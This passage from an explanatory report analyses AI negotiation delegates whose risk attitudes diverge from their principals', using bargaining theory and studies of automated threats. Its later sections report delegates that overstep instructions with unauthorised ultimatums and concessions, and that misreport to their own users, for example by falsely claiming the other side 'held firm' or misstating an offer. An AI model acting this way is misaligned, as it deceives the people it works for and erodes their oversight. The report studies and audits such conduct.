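If B also switches to a risk-neutral delegate, the positions are identical again and both sides return to 50. Neither gains anything, but the range between them shrinks from 60 to 20, which leaves less room for mistakes.

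### When the other side's limit is unknown

All of this assumes that each delegate knows what the other would accept, but in a real negotiation it usually has to guess. Suppose that B's side will accept 20 with probability q, and otherwise needs 51. At even odds, a delegate with an r of about 1.54 would need 51, so A may be unsure only whether B has sent a faithful delegate or a bold one. A's delegate makes one final offer, and if B refuses, they fight.

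Only two offers make sense. Offering 51 satisfies B in either case and leaves A with a sure 49. Offering 20 leaves A with 80 if B accepts and leads to the fight if B refuses.

For a faithful delegate, the sure 49 has a utility of √49, or 7. The low offer has an expected utility of

q × √80 + (1 − q) × 4.47,

which exceeds 7 only if q is above about 0.57. A risk-neutral delegate compares 49 with q × 80 + (1 − q) × 40, and makes the low offer whenever q is above about 0.23.

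When q is 0.4, the faithful delegate offers 51 and always gets an agreement, while the risk-neutral delegate offers 20 and the negotiation breaks down 60 per cent of the time. Both delegates have the same information and the same estimate of the odds.

A much smaller gap is enough to cause this. In general, a delegate makes the low offer when q is greater than 2 × (49/80)^r − 1.

| r of A's delegate | Makes the low offer if q is above | Chance of breakdown when q = 0.4 |
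|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.23 | 60% |
| 2 | 0 (always makes it) | 60% |

When q is 0.4, the behaviour changes at an r of about 0.73. A delegate with an r of 0.8, only one row away from its principal on Holt and Laury's price list, breaks off 60 per cent of these negotiations, while a faithful delegate breaks off none. The same gap makes no difference when q is 0.2, because both delegates offer 51, or when q is 0.7, because both offer 20. A risk gap matters most when the decision is close, so test negotiations with no close decisions can miss it completely.

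Average earnings would not reveal the problem either. At q = 0.4 the low offer brings A 56 on average, compared with 49 for the safe one, so an evaluator who ranked delegates by mean payout would choose the one that keeps ending up in fights. Yet the gamble is worth only 39.2 to A's principal. The average is more useful to a firm that buys from thousands of small suppliers, because it can set its losses against its gains, and it may well want its delegate to be close to risk-neutral on each contract. A principal with one house to sell or one war to avoid has no other gains to offset a loss.

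When the risk-neutral delegate ends up in a fight, it has missed an agreement that both delegates would have preferred. B needs 51 and A's delegate would accept anything above 40, which leaves a range of 9. This breakdown required both A's boldness and its ignorance of B's limit, so it is harder to say which was responsible. The case is simpler for a delegate with an r of 2, which needs 56.6. No split would give it that much and B 51, so knowing B's limit would not have prevented the fight.

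Fearon explains that A's delegate cannot learn what B would accept by asking. If saying "we need 51" brought a better offer, a B that would have accepted 20 would say it too. A signal is informative only if sending it is risky or harmful enough to B that a bluffer would not do it, and such a signal may itself make a fight more likely. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect on German leaders, because they knew that Russia had a reason to exaggerate. The German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" in a cable to London.

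The risk jumps from 0 to 60 per cent partly because B is assumed to have just two possible limits. With a continuous spread of limits, it rises more gradually. In Florida State University's version, a nation decides how much of a disputed territory to seize without knowing how costly its opponent would find a war. Suppose the odds of winning are even and a war would cost the first nation 0.2, where holding the whole territory is worth 1. If the nation is risk-neutral, it does best by seizing enough to hold 90 per cent of the territory, at a 40 per cent risk of war. With an r of 0.5 and the same cost in utility, it would stop at about 66 per cent, at a 16 per cent risk. Fearon describes the same trade-off for states in general, in which a larger seizure is worth more if the other side accepts it but is more likely to start a war.

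The result also depends on A's delegate making a single final offer. Leventoglu and Tarar point out in *Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?* (2008) that take-it-or-leave-it models give the parties no peaceful way to reach a second round, and that under a different procedure they can agree after some delay. If A's delegate could offer 20 and then raise it to 51, some of the fights would become delayed agreements. But a B that would accept 20 as a final offer might refuse it if it expected a second offer, so the low opening would work less often. The 60 per cent figure therefore fits a delegate that issues real ultimatums better than one that is free to keep talking.

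### Leaders who gain more than they risk

Fearon deliberately leaves out leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while others bear the losses. In *Political Bias and War*, the economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli build their model around such leaders. They treat a leader as an agent who bargains on behalf of a country, and define the leader's bias as the leader's share of any gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country has at risk. A ruler who would receive 2 per cent of the gains and bear 1 per cent of the losses has a bias of 2. An unbiased leader has a bias of 1. A leader who would lose office after a defeat may have a bias below 1 and be less willing to fight than the country as a whole.

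In their model a war costs each country a fraction C of its wealth, win or lose, and the winner also takes a fraction G of the loser's wealth. Call the possible attacker country 2, with bias B₂, wealth w₂ and a chance p of winning, and call its target country 1. The leader of country 2 wants war if

B₂ × p × G × w₁ > (C + (1 − p) × G) × w₂.

On the left is the expected gain, enlarged by the bias, and on the right the expected loss.

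In an example with G = 0.4 and C = 0.1, two countries each have a wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. The war costs each country 10 whoever wins, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. Each country's expected gain is therefore 20, and its expected loss is 30, including the cost of the war. A leader with bias B values the war at 20B − 30, which is −10 for an unbiased leader (B = 1) and positive when B is above 1.5.

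If only one of the leaders wants war, the other may be able to prevent it with a payment. An unbiased leader would pay up to 10 to avoid the war. A leader with a bias of 2 values the war at 10 and counts each unit of payment as two, so a payment of 5 is enough. The other cases follow from the same reasoning.

| Bias of the target's leader | Bias of the attacker's leader | Most the target will pay | Least the attacker will accept | Result |
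|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 5 | Peace |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 10 | Peace, just |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 12.5 | War |
| 1.4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | War |

In the last row, the target's leader doesn't want war, since a bias of 1.4 is below 1.5. But this leader sees the war as a loss of only 2 and won't concede the 5 that would prevent it. An unbiased leader would have conceded it. A slight bias on the side that wants peace can therefore cause a war by making its leader too reluctant to concede, and someone who looked only for the aggressor would miss this cause.

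Jackson and Morelli's general condition for a payment to keep the peace, when country 2 wants war and country 1 does not, is

C/G ≥ (1 − p) × (B₁ × B₂ − 1) / (1 + B₂ × w₁/w₂).

If both leaders are unbiased, the right-hand side is zero, so some payment always works. In the example, C/G is 0.25. The right-hand side is 0.17 for biases of 1 and 2, and 0.3 for both pairs that end in war. The two biases appear as a product, so a larger bias in one leader increases the effect of the other's bias.

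The condition also assumes that the country taking the money can be held to its promise not to attack. Otherwise, a payment can make the attacker strong enough to attack anyway. In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, a payment of 8 prevents a war but a payment of 10 does not, because the extra 2 raises the attacker's chance of winning from about a half to three-quarters.

Like a risk-seeking delegate, a biased leader may choose a fight that their principal would avoid. But bias changes how much weight an agent gives to gains relative to losses, whereas r changes its attitude to risk. Jackson and Morelli's leaders are all risk-neutral, so one with a bias of 2 is indifferent between a sure gain of 50 and an even chance of gaining 100 or nothing, because the bias doubles both options. A delegate with an r of 2 takes the gamble. An unbiased, risk-neutral agent refuses an even chance of gaining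 40 or losing 50, since the gamble loses 5 on average, but it is accepted by the leader with a bias of 2, who counts the gain as 80.

Holt and Laury's price list includes only gains, so an AI whose objective counted gains in full and losses at half their value would appear risk-neutral on it. A tester needs gambles with possible losses to find the bias. Training the AI on lotteries with different prizes wouldn't remove the bias, because the objective would still undercount losses.

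Jackson and Morelli also ask what kind of leader a country should want. If payments are impossible, it should want an unbiased leader, who will decide as a representative citizen would. If payments are possible, a biased leader can benefit the country. Suppose each of the two countries in the example may choose a leader with a bias of 1 or 3. If one chooses 3 and the other 1, the country with the biased leader receives 10 and there is no war. If both choose 3, war is unavoidable. In every peaceful equilibrium of their more general game, neither leader has a bias below 1 and at least one has a bias above 1. Like the 11.5 that A won with a risk-neutral delegate, the gain from a biased leader disappears if both sides try for it.

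The danger grows when a country must choose its leader before it knows what the dispute will be about. In another of their examples, G may turn out to be 0.4 or 0.6, and one country chooses its leader first. A leader with a bias of 3 extracts 10 if G is 0.4 but causes a war if G is 0.6. A leader with a bias of 2 always keeps the peace and extracts 5 or 10. A country that cares only about its average result does better with the more aggressive leader if the chance that G is 0.4 is above 80 per cent, so it would accept up to a 20 per cent risk of a war it could have avoided. Krainin and Slinkman's *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* (2017), which extends the model to leaders who stay in power for a long time, finds that a country able to select its leader always selects one biased towards war. Some of the wars in that model come only after a substantial delay, so a long peaceful record under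 such a leader is weak evidence of safety.

### Does the bolder side always do better?

The rule that less risk-averse bargainers do better, which led to A's 61.5, is one of the most quoted results in bargaining theory, but it depends heavily on its assumptions.

No division of the 100 involves any risk, so it isn't obvious why attitudes to risk should affect the division. In the usual theory, r describes both how an agent treats gambles and how quickly extra money loses its value for that agent. Volij and Winter separate the two using the economist Menahem Yaari's theory, in which a person's attitude to risk changes the weight they give to probabilities but not the value of money. If both sides are risk-averse in this sense, their attitudes have no effect on Nash's solution, but if both are risk-seeking, the one who becomes more risk-seeking gets less.

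Even within the usual theory, Nash's solution depends on how a bargainer feels about gambles that involve breakdown or other bad outcomes, not about gambles among good ones. Rausser and Simon (2016) show this in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, and call the link between risk aversion and weak bargaining "highly fragile". For any bargainer, they can construct another who is more cautious about every gamble except those that involve breakdown or a comparably bad deal, and who still gets better terms from every opponent. An AI like this would look cautious on most lottery tests and then bargain hard, which is a further reason to test a delegate with choices that include the actual breakdown.

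The bargaining procedure can reverse the rule. In *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, Osborne studies a war of attrition, in which the parties make incompatible demands and each waits for the other to give in. They can produce something valuable together only once they agree how to share it, so both lose by waiting. Neither knows how risk-averse the other is, and the more risk-averse negotiators give in sooner.

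If all the negotiators come from a single population, the usual rule holds, and an increase in other people's risk aversion never hurts a negotiator and sometimes helps. If they come from two populations, such as buyers and sellers, greater risk aversion among the sellers makes some buyers worse off. In equilibrium, the buyers must concede at a rate that makes the sellers indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little longer. When some sellers become more risk-averse, waiting appeals to them less, so the buyers must concede sooner to keep them indifferent. The less risk-averse sellers can then hold out longer, which hurts the buyers. In a version where the parties also choose their opening demands, a less risk-averse negotiator can benefit from posing as a more risk-averse one.

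Osborne's reversal requires negotiators to vary their timing at random in exactly the right proportions, which people and language models probably don't do. But the usual rule needs special conditions too. Osborne notes that if the equilibrium involves no randomness, as in Ariel Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, a change in one side's risk aversion that leaves its preferences among risk-free outcomes unchanged has no effect on the other side's payoff. The 61.5 is therefore what a bold delegate may win under one theory. The width of the range depends only on each delegate refusing whatever it likes less than the fight.

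Some experimental evidence comes from people bargaining over money. Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2014), in *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, paired 48 students at Maastricht University and gave each pair four minutes to agree on how to divide a random sum that averaged €20. The pair bargained over the size of a fixed payment to one player. The other player, the residual claimant, would get whatever was left after a computer drew the actual sum. If they didn't agree, both got nothing. The players could exchange only offers, and afterwards the researchers measured each person's risk aversion with a set of lotteries.

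| Possible sums, all equally likely (€) | Average fixed payment when the pair agreed (€) | Pairs that failed to agree |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.16 | 4.2% |
| 16, 20 or 24 | 9.68 | 6.2% |
| 16 or 24 | 9.61 | 14.6% |
| 12, 20 or 28 | 9.09 | 10.4% |
| 12 or 28 | 8.80 | 18.8% |

In line with the usual rule, players who were more risk-averse got worse agreements in either role, for a given set of possible sums. The effect was modest, though. The researchers estimated that a difference in risk attitude equal to that between an r of 0.5 and an r of 0.8, in the player who received the fixed payment, would change that payment by about 60 cents. When the sum was certain, nearly all the pairs who agreed split it equally, whatever their attitudes to risk. A bold delegate in a negotiation with an obvious even split may therefore gain much less than Nash's formula predicts, at least against people.

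Disagreement was more common with every risky sum than with the certain one, although the theory predicts that everyone will agree. Few negotiations failed, 2 of 48 for the certain sum and 9 of 48 for the riskiest, and only the rise for the riskiest sum was statistically significant. In a second experiment, the residual claimants chose between two sets of possible sums, and the disagreement rate was 5 to 8 percentage points higher in bargaining over the riskier set.

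Unlike in the example of dividing 100, the risk here lies in the agreement itself, while breakdown gives a certain zero. Boldness also does not seem to have caused the extra failures. In the published version, *Bargaining with a residual claimant* (2021), Embrey and colleagues find evidence that players in the two roles developed different ideas of a fair deal. When the sum was certain, both put the fair payment at just under €10. With the riskiest sum, the players with fixed payments still put it at €9.58, while the residual claimants thought €8.06 was fair because they were bearing the risk. A delegate with exactly its principal's r could still break off a negotiation if it judges differently how much the party that bears the risk deserves.

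## Checking whether the bolder negotiator was chosen on purpose

A cautious principal may have good reason to send a bolder delegate, because the other side concedes more to a negotiator who is more willing to walk away. In the example of dividing 100, B conceded more to A's risk-neutral delegate for this reason. A risk gap therefore does not prove that something went wrong. An evaluator has to find out whether the principal wanted the gap and exactly what the principal agreed to.

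### Hiring someone who won't back down

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes two ways a principal can use an agent to strengthen its position. One is to give the agent instructions that are hard to change, and let the other side see them. If a buyer's board has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, the seller gains nothing by arguing with the agent. This works even if the agent has no taste for risk. The other is to use an agent with different incentives. An insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than a private motorist can, because it has to carry out its threats to protect its reputation in later cases.

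In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling adds harsher examples, such as extortionists who employ sadists to collect the money. He concludes that it can be rational to choose an irrational agent, because the agent will do what the principal might be unwilling to do once a threat has failed.

He illustrates this with a small game in which the other side moves first and the principal, or the principal's agent, responds. The table gives the payoffs, with the moves named as they might be in a negotiation.

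| Other side's move | Response | Principal gets | Other side gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concede | Insist | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Concede | Give way | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Stand firm | Insist | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Stand firm | Give way | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Without an agent, the other side stands firm because it knows the principal will then give way to get 1 rather than 0. The agent, however, does better by insisting, whatever the other side does. If the principal irreversibly hands the decision to the agent, the other side gets 3 by conceding and 2 by standing firm, so it concedes. The principal then gets 5, or 3 after paying the agent 2, which is still more than the 1 it would get without an agent.

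### Posing as risk-neutral

Schelling's agents differ from their principals in many ways. The classic result about risk attitudes, from Crawford and Varian's *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (1979), concerns bargainers who can misrepresent their own attitudes. Kıbrıs (2002) explains in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* that a bargainer under Nash's solution gains by claiming to be less risk-averse, whatever the other side claims.

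The reason is easy to see if breakdown leaves both sides with nothing. Suppose that A claims an exponent of a and B claims an exponent of b. Nash's solution then maximizes x^a × (100 − x)^b, which gives A a share of

100 × a / (a + b).

Two bargainers who truthfully claim 0.5 get 50 each. If A claims 1 instead, A gets 66.7 and B gets 33.3. B can get back to 50 by also claiming 1. A's share always rises with the value A claims, so A should claim the highest value that anyone will believe. Crawford and Varian's bargainers cannot claim to be risk-seeking, so both claim to be risk-neutral and split the money equally, as they would have if both had been honest.

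That upper limit keeps the contest harmless, because two risk-neutral delegates can still agree. If each principal could choose any r, each would want a bolder delegate than the other's, until the delegates had no bargaining range left.

Pretending to be bold is also safer than being bold, because a negotiator who is pretending can still accept a poor offer at the last moment, while a delegate whose r is 1 will fight rather than take less than 40. The result therefore explains why a principal would want to look bold, but an actually bold delegate is worth the risk only if the principal can't create the same impression more safely.

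Posing as bold doesn't always work either. In Osborne's war of attrition, a negotiator gains nothing when more of the people on the same side are less risk-averse, even though opponents then have more reason to expect boldness. Principals also may not get exactly the delegate they intended. Burtraw's *Bargaining with Noisy Delegation* (1993) studies principals who communicate their instructions imperfectly and finds that their agents sometimes fail to agree and need another procedure, such as arbitration, to settle the dispute. People who write instructions for an AI negotiator are in much the same position as these principals.

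### Who decides what happens after a breakdown

A bold delegate is more dangerous if it also controls what happens when talks fail. *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation* (Segendorff, 1998) compares delegates with and without this power.

In his model, two nations each divide one unit of resources between a private good, such as health care, and a public good that benefits both, such as cutting carbon emissions. If a nation contributes x to the public good and the other contributes y, a citizen of the first nation has a utility of

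θ × ln(1 − x) + x + y,

where θ measures the citizen's taste for the private good. Suppose that both principals have a θ of 0.2. Without an agreement, each contributes until the last bit costs as much in health care as it brings her in cleaner air, which happens at 1 − θ, or 0.8. But each contribution also helps the other nation. If the principals bargain in person and count both benefits, they agree on 1 − θ/2, or 0.9 each.

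Each principal may appoint any citizen of her nation as a delegate to bargain in her place. The delegates then reach the agreement given by Nash's solution.

Under what Segendorff calls weak delegation, the principals decide what to contribute if their delegates fail to agree. Each nation therefore contributes 0.8 after a breakdown, whoever the delegates are. A principal can always appoint herself, and she would never sign an agreement that was worse for her than breakdown. Any other delegate she picks in equilibrium must serve her at least as well as appointing herself would. Segendorff proves that both principals are strictly better off than with no agreement, though at least one does worse than if both had bargained in person.

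In strong delegation, the delegates also decide what their nations contribute after a breakdown. Suppose one principal bargains in person and the other sends a delegate with a θ of 0.5, who would contribute only 0.5 if talks failed. Breakdown is then much worse for the nation without a delegate, so it concedes more. Under Nash's solution, it contributes about 0.92 and the delegate's nation contributes about 0.69. The principal who sent the delegate gets 1.380, compared with 1.340 if both had bargained in person, and the other gets only 1.099. The other principal can do better by sending a similar delegate, but then both get 1.223, less than they would have had with no agreement.

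| Arrangement | Delegates' θ | Each nation contributes | Each principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | – | 0.80 | 1.278 |
| Principals bargain in person | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.340 |
| Weak delegation | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.327 |
| Strong delegation | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.223 |

Segendorff compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. He proves that strong delegation leaves both principals worse off than no agreement whenever neither principal randomizes or picks the most extreme delegate available. In a second essay, he lets each principal choose how much power to give their delegate, and both give full power. Principals will therefore not choose weak delegation on their own, even though it is better for both. Something outside the negotiation, such as a rule about what delegates may do, would have to impose it.

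These delegates differ from their principals in what they want, not only in their attitudes to risk. Their utility curves bend more sharply than their principals', which on its own would weaken them in bargaining, but their threat to contribute little outweighs this. They also always reach an agreement, so the harm comes from a bad deal rather than a conflict. The figures therefore cannot be used to estimate how often AI delegates whose risk attitudes differ from their principals' will end up in conflict.

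It still matters who controls the breakdown. If two delegates with an r of 2 fail to divide the 100 but can only report back, their principals can still settle on 50 each. If the delegates can start the fight themselves, the principals lose that chance. An AI that is only allowed to stop negotiating with a supplier is much closer to the weak form than one that is also allowed to cancel the existing contract or file a claim.

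Segendorff assumes that a principal can bind herself to leave the delegate in charge, which few users of an AI do. Kosterina (2020), in *Delegated Bargaining*, models a principal who decides in each round whether to take over from a delegate who knows more about what an agreement would cost. The delegate can still help, but only early in the talks, and by less than if the principal could commit to delegating permanently. Kosterina's delegates are better informed rather than bolder, but the same problem probably affects bold delegates, because a counterparty who expects the user to step in has less reason to give way to the AI.

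### Threatening to let a computer decide

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether people take a nuclear threat more seriously when a machine would carry it out. Dead Hand, a Soviet Cold War system, is a partial precedent. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it had no link to the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a bunker.

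In the experiments, British participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. At first Vladimir Putin gives NATO a vague warning not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. He then threatens to answer any such attack with at least one nuclear weapon. Depending on the version, either Putin keeps control of the launch or an AI system will launch automatically as soon as Russia's sensors detect the attack.

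Schwartz and Horowitz ran this experiment with 800 members of the public in 2023 and about 1,060 in 2024, each of whom read one of the two explicit threats. The 2024 version was a harder test because it left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Later that year they ran the experiment with 117 members of Parliament, who read both threats in random order.

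In the first experiment, making the threat explicit raised the share of the public who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, from 35 to 56 per cent, and lowered support for crossing it from 54 to 45 per cent. The table shows the effect of adding automation to an explicit threat.

| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia carries out the threat | Support for crossing the line | Perceived chance of an accidental launch |
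|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament | No significant difference | 9 points lower | No significant difference |

The politicians thought the automated threat was about as likely to end in a nuclear attack as the threat that Putin controlled (39.1 per cent against 38.5), yet they were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, or may have expected the public to forgive them more easily for backing down.

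The threats also had drawbacks for the country making them. Compared with the vague warning, both explicit threats made the public see Russia as more dangerous, support more military spending and become less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automation did not significantly add to these reactions, but it did make the public more afraid of an accident. That fear could discourage a government from building such a system, but it could also lead the government's opponents to concede.

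These experiments give inconsistent support to Schelling's idea that giving up control can win concessions. They measured opinions about an imaginary crisis in which the AI follows a fixed rule and never negotiates. A delegate that is merely more willing to gamble than its principal would be harder to recognize and so probably less intimidating.

### When the other side can't see the gap

Participants in both explicit versions also read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz note that doubt about this could weaken the threat. Schelling made the same point about commitments in general, calling them a "needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can see and understand them.

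In the example of dividing 100, hiding a gap can leave A's principal worse off. Suppose that A's delegate has an r of 2, but B thinks it is faithful and makes a final offer of 50. The delegate needs at least 56.6, so it refuses and they fight. The fight is worth only 20 to A's principal, who has an r of 0.5. If B had known about the delegate, B would have done better to offer 57 and keep 43 than to fight, and A's principal would have received 57.

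A hidden gap between the risk attitudes of principal and agent may sometimes help the principal. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, finds that a contract the other side cannot observe does not act as a commitment if everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of employing an agent, and if principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz adds that these conditions typically fail, so terms that a principal wrote for some other reason, such as motivating the agent, may also commit the agent credibly in dealings with others. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, describe further cases where hidden delegation benefits the principal. Whether it does depends on the kind of delegation, whether the game is repeated, and the chance that the other side will find out.

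For an AI, this means a gap need not be visible in the particular negotiation. If suppliers know that a certain model rarely backs down, they may concede to any firm that seems to be using it. A delegate that negotiates hundreds of contracts will also acquire a reputation, so a gap that causes only breakdowns in the first month may bring better terms by the sixth. It is hard to see where an advantage would come from in a single dispute with someone who knows nothing about the delegate.

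### What the principal knew and chose

After its delegate loses a supplier, a firm may say that it wanted a tough negotiator, or that it had no idea the delegate would go so far. Both claims are easy to make afterwards, so an evaluator should rely on records from before the negotiation.

A company knew about the gap in risk attitudes if it had given its managers and the delegate the same choices and seen the delegate gamble more. It would learn much less from a setting labelled "firm", because the label could mean that the delegate concedes more slowly, not that it is more willing to lose the deal.

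A firm may know that its AI negotiator is bolder than the firm itself without having chosen it for that reason. It may have picked the negotiator because it was cheap, or left a default unchanged. By contrast, a country in Jackson and Morelli's model that picks a biased leader does so to gain a bargaining advantage. Good evidence of a deliberate choice would be a record showing that the firm considered a more cautious negotiator and rejected it because it expected the bolder one to get better terms.

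If the firm chose a bold delegate on purpose, it should also have had some way of letting the other side know, such as publishing the delegate's limits or relying on the model's reputation. A firm that hid the delegate's boldness in a one-off negotiation took on the extra risk without most of the benefit. In that case the mistake was the firm's, and the delegate may have behaved exactly as the firm wished.

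The final question is whether the principal accepted the added chance of breakdown. In the earlier example of a single final offer, the risk-neutral delegate earned more on average than the faithful one but ended up in a fight 60 per cent of the time. A principal who chose it after seeing only the average earnings did not agree to that many fights.

### Approving a threat and approving its execution

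Even a principal who knew all this may later want to stop the agent. In Schelling's game, the agent brings the principal 3 after costs if the other side concedes. But if the other side stands firm, perhaps because it misunderstood the arrangement, the agent still insists, and the principal gets nothing and owes the agent 1. Giving way would have brought the principal 1.

If f is the chance that the other side stands firm, hiring the agent is worth

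3 × (1 − f) − 1 × f = 3 − 4f.

This is more than the 1 the principal would get without an agent, as long as f is below one half. When f is 20 per cent, the policy is worth 2.2, so the principal has good reason to approve it. But even a principal who approves the policy would rather the agent gave way whenever the threat fails.

Carrying out the threat in such cases is not always a betrayal. The other side conceded in the other 80 per cent of cases only because it believed the agent would insist, and an agent that gave way whenever the principal had regrets would soon stop winning concessions. If the principal understood the policy and had a sound estimate of f, the principal agreed to the occasional conflict. Whether the conflict was unendorsed depends on whether the evaluator is judging the decision to appoint the delegate or the decision to carry out the threat, so a report on the incident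 should give a separate answer for each.

Approval of the policy also covers only the situations the policy was meant for. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear strike. As Schwartz and Horowitz recount, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, believed that it was a computer error and did not report it to his superiors. A government could sincerely endorse automatic retaliation against a real attack and still be horrified by retaliation against a false alarm. Similarly, a firm may approve of its delegate cancelling a contract to punish a supplier's refusal, but not of the delegate cancelling because it misread a late reply as a refusal.

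## Finding unauthorised commitments in the negotiation record

An evaluator has to go through the negotiation move by move to find out whether a delegate went beyond what its principal had approved. This requires a record, in time order, of the principal's instructions, the messages between principal and delegate, the messages between the two sides, and the delegate's actions. Many systems also keep the private notes that a language model writes before it acts.

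The auditor first lists every demand, deadline, threat and "final" offer that the delegate sent, and matches each one to the instruction that allowed it, as worded at the time. Some entries will contradict an instruction. More will have no source, which is often harmless because nobody writes instructions for every sentence of a negotiation. A principal who asks for "a good price" has presumably allowed some haggling, but a move that could end the talks needs a clearer instruction than that.

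For each entry without a good source, the auditor estimates how much it added to the chance of breakdown, then considers what the principal would have said at that moment.

Four moves from the transcripts that Pan and colleagues published illustrate such a list. The first is the ultimatum described at the start of this report.

| What the delegate did | What its principal wanted | Finding |
|---|---|---|
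| Called a target "non-negotiable" | "A strong target, not a hard minimum" | Contradicts the instruction |
| Warned that small concessions would leave both sides with nothing | The highest possible payment | No source for the warning |
| Called a demand for $43 its "final ask" | One last push for $43, then $41 if the other side held firm | Demand allowed, but not really final |
| Agreed to pay $43 without making a counteroffer | An offer of $42 first, and $43 only if the other side refused | Unauthorised concession |

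The delegate that gave the warning had 30 of its 40 turns left, and it wrote in its private notes for the same turn that there was no urgency. It was therefore bluffing, not misjudging the time. A model's notes are not always a reliable guide to why it acts, but these at least show that it had the right information.

The last two moves come from opposite sides of one negotiation over how to split $100. The delegate that agreed to pay $43 told its principal that the other side had "held firm", although the delegate had never tried the $42 offer. The principal approved the deal. An auditor who checked only for approval would miss this, so the auditor also has to compare each approval with what the principal knew. In another run, a delegate reported an offer of two hats and a ball when the real offer was only the hats. Its user approved the offer as reported but rejected the real one.

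### How much risk a single sentence adds

In Pan and colleagues' bicycle sale, the seller's payoff is the price minus $650 and the buyer's is $750 minus the price. The two are again dividing 100, but here both get nothing if talks break down. Suppose the buyer has offered $700, and the seller has told the delegate to aim for $720 but take $700 if necessary. The table compares two ways of asking for $720, using invented odds. The last column gives the certainty equivalent for a seller with an r of 0.5.

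| Wording | Buyer pays $720 | Sale at $700 | Buyer leaves | Average payoff | Worth to the seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We were hoping for $720" | 20% | 78% | 2% | 53.0 | 51.7 |
| "$720 is non-negotiable" | 70% | 15% | 15% | 56.5 | 47.8 |

The ultimatum adds 13 percentage points to the chance of breakdown. It raises the average payoff by 3.5 but makes the negotiation worth about 4 less to this seller, who would have told the delegate not to send it. A seller with an r above about 0.7 would have told the delegate to send it. The auditor therefore needs to know the principal's risk attitude, as well as the added risk, to judge the ultimatum.

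If the other side was a language model, the auditor can estimate the odds of breakdown by replaying the negotiation from just before the ultimatum, using the original wording in some replays and a softer version in others. If the true breakdown rates are 15 per cent with the original wording and 2 per cent with the softer version, 100 replays of each will measure the difference to within about 8 percentage points. This is enough to show that the ultimatum was dangerous, but not to settle a close case. If the other side was a person or an unknown system, the auditor has to rely on similar past negotiations, and the estimate will be much rougher.

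Before the principal learns how the negotiation ended, the auditor should ask whether they would have authorised the ultimatum. A seller who knows that the buyer left will be tempted to say no, and one who got $720 will be tempted to say yes. The question should describe only the buyer's offer, the proposed wording and the estimated odds.

### What changes when a user is present

Pan and colleagues' delegates hardened a preference in 17.35 per cent of runs with a user and 2.92 per cent of runs without one. Part of this difference probably comes from longer negotiations. Delegates with a user made 5.0 offers on average, against 2.9 for those without, and so had more chances to harden a preference. But a difference remains per offer, with about 3.5 cases per hundred offers with a user and 1.0 without. Some of the rest may come from the study's design. Delegates without a user worked from a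 written description of the payoffs, whereas users described what they wanted in conversation, which gave delegates more flexible targets to misstate.

Users did get better results, with payouts 13.7 per cent higher on average. Their delegates also opened with more ambitious offers and conceded in smaller steps. Ambitious openings were clearly correlated with payout (median 0.39), while preference hardening was barely correlated with it (0.08). If the ultimatums raised payouts so little, hardly any principal would want the added risk, whatever their r. But the correlation doesn't prove this, because delegates may resort to ultimatums when a negotiation is already going badly, which would hide any benefit.

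Delegates misled the other side more often when they had a user, even one who answered every question with a phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". They did so in 2.6 per cent of runs without a user, 3.7 per cent with this passive user and 5.5 per cent with an active one. The gain in payout disappeared when the user was passive. Misleading conduct here covers false statements about the state of the talks, invented urgency and offers of terms outside the negotiation, but not preference hardening.

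Delegates also misled their own users in 14.3 per cent of runs. The rate was 50 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra, so how far users can trust a delegate's reports depends heavily on which model they use.

GPT-5.6 Terra played the users in the main runs, and at least one of these simulated users had instructions never to strengthen a soft target into a strict constraint. That may be why the user in the "strong target" case was so explicit. Real people seldom spell out what their delegate must not infer, and many find it hard to write useful instructions. A real audit will probably find fewer plain contradictions than this one and more moves that no instruction covers.

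The 17.35 per cent is only a rate of misstated preferences. Some of the misstatements may have come from delegates bolder than their users, but the study cannot show how many because it measured conduct and not risk attitude.

Pan and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol label the 11,200 transcripts because there were too many to read closely. To check its labels, one of them labelled 229 turns from 20 negotiations by hand. They scored the agreement on a scale that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.94 at identifying negotiations with a hardened preference and 0.84 at identifying those with misleading conduct. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.58 on misleading conduct. A firm that automates its audits should check its own labeller in the same way, since a weak one could make a delegate look much better behaved than it is.

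### Firm agents and cold agents

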